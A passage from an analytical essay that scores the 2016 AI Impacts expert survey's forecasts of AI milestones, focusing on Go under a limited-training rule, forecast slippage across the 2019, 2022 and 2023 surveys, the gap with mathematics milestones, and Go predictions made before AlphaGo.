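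The researchers were less good at judging which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance, the share that labs met, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, so the researchers deserve credit for coming close to it, but their different dates for different milestones added little accuracy. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gives a score of about 0.27, averaged over all possible shuffles. The author got 0.31 from a single random shuffle, which makes the original order look more informative than the average does.

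Rounding lowered Go's error. Its 50% date was 8.5 years away, so it counted as a 10% forecast with an error of 0.01, whereas the fitted curve gives 26% at 5.5 years, for an error of 0.07. The verdict on Go also affects the overall score more than most others do. Counting Go as feasible would raise its error to 0.81 and the overall score from 0.21 to 0.24. Changing the verdict on folding laundry or the video game Angry Birds would have no effect, because both counted as 50% forecasts.

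Such changes are quite possible, because the author counted only public achievements and called the verdicts somewhat subjective. An earlier version of the post had a score of 0.19. The blogger Scott Alexander then objected to the verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining a program's moves, and the author reversed both. A commenter asked what labs could have done if they had tried. The author guessed a 40–50% chance that they would have met two of four unmet milestones, one of which was Go, but had thought about this for less than 15 minutes and put little weight on it.

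The author found that AI had progressed more slowly than forecast in games and robotics, and faster in text and code. Labs had met none of the three robotics milestones and only one of the seven game-playing milestones, poker. They had met six milestones that were forecast to have a 10% chance of being met, and four of those involved writing text or code.

Go fits this pattern, but the pattern may partly reflect what labs chose to work on. Respondents had to ignore that choice in their forecasts, but a count of public achievements depends on it. Sources also disagree about whether some game milestones have been met. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted the "all Atari games" milestone as met by Agent57, while Rethink Priorities counted it as unmet.

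Zhang and colleagues made their own count and found that labs had met two milestones by 1 January 2022, while the 2016 respondents had expected 3.9 (95% interval 1 to 7). This expected number is lower than Rethink Priorities' nine, probably because Zhang and colleagues used answers to both versions of the question, and the fixed-years answers were generally later. Neither count is evidence that the researchers were badly wrong about the overall pace.

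### Why the Go date slipped

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with the same Go question. In his 2023 article for Asterisk, Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 medians for a 50% chance, using the fixed-probabilities answers. The table shows some of the largest changes and two more typical ones.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | +8 |
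| **Go milestone** | **2024.5** | **2032** | **+7.5** |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | +4 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | +1 |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2046 | 2032 | −14 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | −24 |
| Do publishable mathematical research | 2066 | 2037 | −29 |

The forecast date for the Go milestone slipped by 7.5 years between 2016 and 2022, so the milestone was expected to be further away in 2022 than it had been in 2016. Only poker's date slipped more. The median slip across the 32 milestones was three years.

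Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for the task's difficulty rather than predicting a date. They chose about three years if the task seemed easy, five to ten if it seemed moderately hard and about fifty if it seemed very hard. People who reason this way give the same number whenever someone asks, so their predicted dates get later as time passes. The 2016 panel would then look good mainly because several moderately hard tasks happened to become feasible on schedule. The 2022 medians fit this account, as 22 of the 32 were exactly five or ten years away, and Go's was ten.

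Poker is Alexander's best evidence. The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, and he and his fellow judges agreed that it met the milestone. Yet respondents in 2022 still predicted that the milestone was five years away. Because the question asked about something already done, they may have assumed they had misunderstood it. To check this, Alexander looked at five milestones that he and the other judges agreed ChatGPT had met. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the 2022 survey closed, and respondents had predicted that those milestones were between four and ten years away.

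For Go, however, some of the slip was reasonable, because six years had passed without a program meeting the milestone. The curve fitted to the 2016 medians gave a 30% chance of success by 2022. Someone who believed that curve and saw no success by 2022 should have moved their 50% date to the point where the original curve reaches 65%, which is 30% plus half of the remaining 70%. That point is 11.1 years after the 2016 survey, while the original 50% date was 8.7 years after it. The lack of success by 2022 therefore accounts for about two and a half years of the slip.

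Respondents might also have learned that by 2022 even KataGo was still far over the game limit, and that researchers had shown little interest in reducing the number of games. Someone who followed computer Go could sensibly have made their forecast several more years later. But most respondents probably didn't follow it, and the survey team did not publish reasons for the Go answers.

Repeatedly forecasting the same number of years until a milestone isn't always a mistake, either. If the milestone depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the expected wait stays the same until the breakthrough comes. The 2016 answers don't fit that pattern, though. If such a breakthrough had a 50% chance of arriving within 8.5 years, it would have a 10% chance of arriving within about 1.3 years and a 90% chance within about 28. The group's median answers for those two probabilities were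 3.5 and 19.5 years.

Another, simpler explanation is that different people answered. Only 45 of roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016, and the 2016 median for Go came from perhaps 20 people. If those 20 or so were unusually optimistic, a new group would have given a later date even if opinion in the field had not changed.

The 2023 survey supports this explanation. Grace and colleagues published the full results in October 2025, with 2,778 respondents and about 250 forecasts for each milestone. They show the pooled date for Go only as a point on a chart, but they report that all but six of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and Go does not appear to be one of the six. That puts its pooled date no later than 2033. The pooled date in the 2016 survey was around the end of 2033.

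On the pooled figures, the forecast date for the Go milestone hardly moved or became slightly earlier over seven years, and the time left until that date shrank from 17.6 years to ten at most. This is close to what Alexander would want from a good forecaster. The date slipped by 7.5 years only in the fixed-probabilities answers. Since the pooled date did not slip too, later respondents to the fixed-years question must have been more optimistic than those in 2016, most likely because the small 2016 groups disagreed more than the field as a whole did.

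Between 2022 and 2023, the fixed-probabilities answers for Go moved about a year and a half closer. The 95% interval runs from 1.6 years later to 4.7 years closer, so the shift could easily be due to chance. The 2023 survey covered four more publication venues, but that made little difference, because researchers from the old and new venues gave dates for Go only about three months apart.

Go was unusual in this respect. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later, so Alexander's explanation may still be right for many of the others. The best test would be to ask the same people again, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019, when 41 of the 2016 respondents gave usable milestone forecasts. Those who answered the fixed-probabilities question gave longer waits than before (p = 0.04), but the combined forecasts did not change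 significantly. The team had also changed the wording from "feasible" to "achieved and made public", which should produce later dates anyway, and had dropped the Go item.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed new people in 2019, who gave earlier dates than the 2016 panel for 13 of 18 milestones despite the stricter wording. This doesn't fit the idea that researchers always predict milestones to be the same comfortable number of years away.

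AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, it said the results were coming soon.

### Go and mathematics

In 2016, both groups expected the Go milestone well before AI could match the best students at the Putnam or do publishable mathematical research.

The opposite happened. By the end of 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which are much harder than the Putnam, but no program had met the Go milestone. The research milestone is stricter in one way than solving open problems, because it requires a system to routinely prove publishable theorems that it came up with itself. Even so, AI was far closer to it than the 2016 forecast implied.

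The fixed-years group looks excellent at forecasting if judged only on Go and terrible if judged only on the Putnam, so either score is misleading on its own. The group gave the Putnam milestone a 5% chance of being feasible by mid-2026. Labs whose systems were solving famous research problems within months could surely have met it within a year, so the squared error is 0.90. For Go, the group's squared error is 0.01 if the milestone was not feasible.

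Researchers later corrected the order. In 2019, the new respondents put the Putnam 29 years earlier than the 2016 panel had. In 2022, the median date for a 50% chance of reaching the Putnam milestone was 2027, five years before the date for Go, and the 2023 chart also seems to place the Putnam first. The 2022 forecast for the Putnam was good, but the one for mathematical research, 2037, still looks much too late. The pooled date for solving a long-standing open problem without human help, a task added in 2023, appears to have been later than 2047.

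These changes count against the strongest version of Alexander's argument. If respondents had only repeated time spans that felt comfortable, they would not have cut their forecast for the Putnam from 35 years away to five. They may still have chosen from a few stock answers after deciding that the task was now moderately hard rather than very hard.

Faster progress in mathematics doesn't show that playing Go with few games is harder than proving theorems. A lab working on mathematics can use as much text, computing power and practice as it can get. The Go milestone limits practice to 50,000 games, and extensive practice was the main reason AlphaGo was strong. Labs also had good reasons to work on mathematics and few to work on Go under that limit. The 2016 panel's clearest mistake was to underestimate how far AI would get in mathematics. Its Go forecast may turn out to be reasonable.

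### Forecasts made before AlphaGo

People often cite earlier predictions about Go, which set no limit on training, as proof that experts underestimate AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year and, if that continued, might beat the world champion in "about a decade". Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, also expected it to take about ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, two years after Bostrom's book came out. But Bostrom's estimate applied only if progress continued at the same rate, and DeepMind put far more people and computing power into the problem than earlier teams had.

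Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected to the claim that experts were all surprised, because it rested on selected quotations and nobody had rigorously tried to find out what experts thought. Some people had expected faster progress. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was about a year too early. In 2015, Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on computer poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most.

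By the time of the Lee match, forecasters had also seen AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. On the eve of the first game, users of the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 65% and 64% chance of winning, respectively. The evidence suggests that some prominent people expected the win much too late. It can't show how wrong the field as a whole was, because there was no earlier survey like the one AI Impacts ran in 2016.
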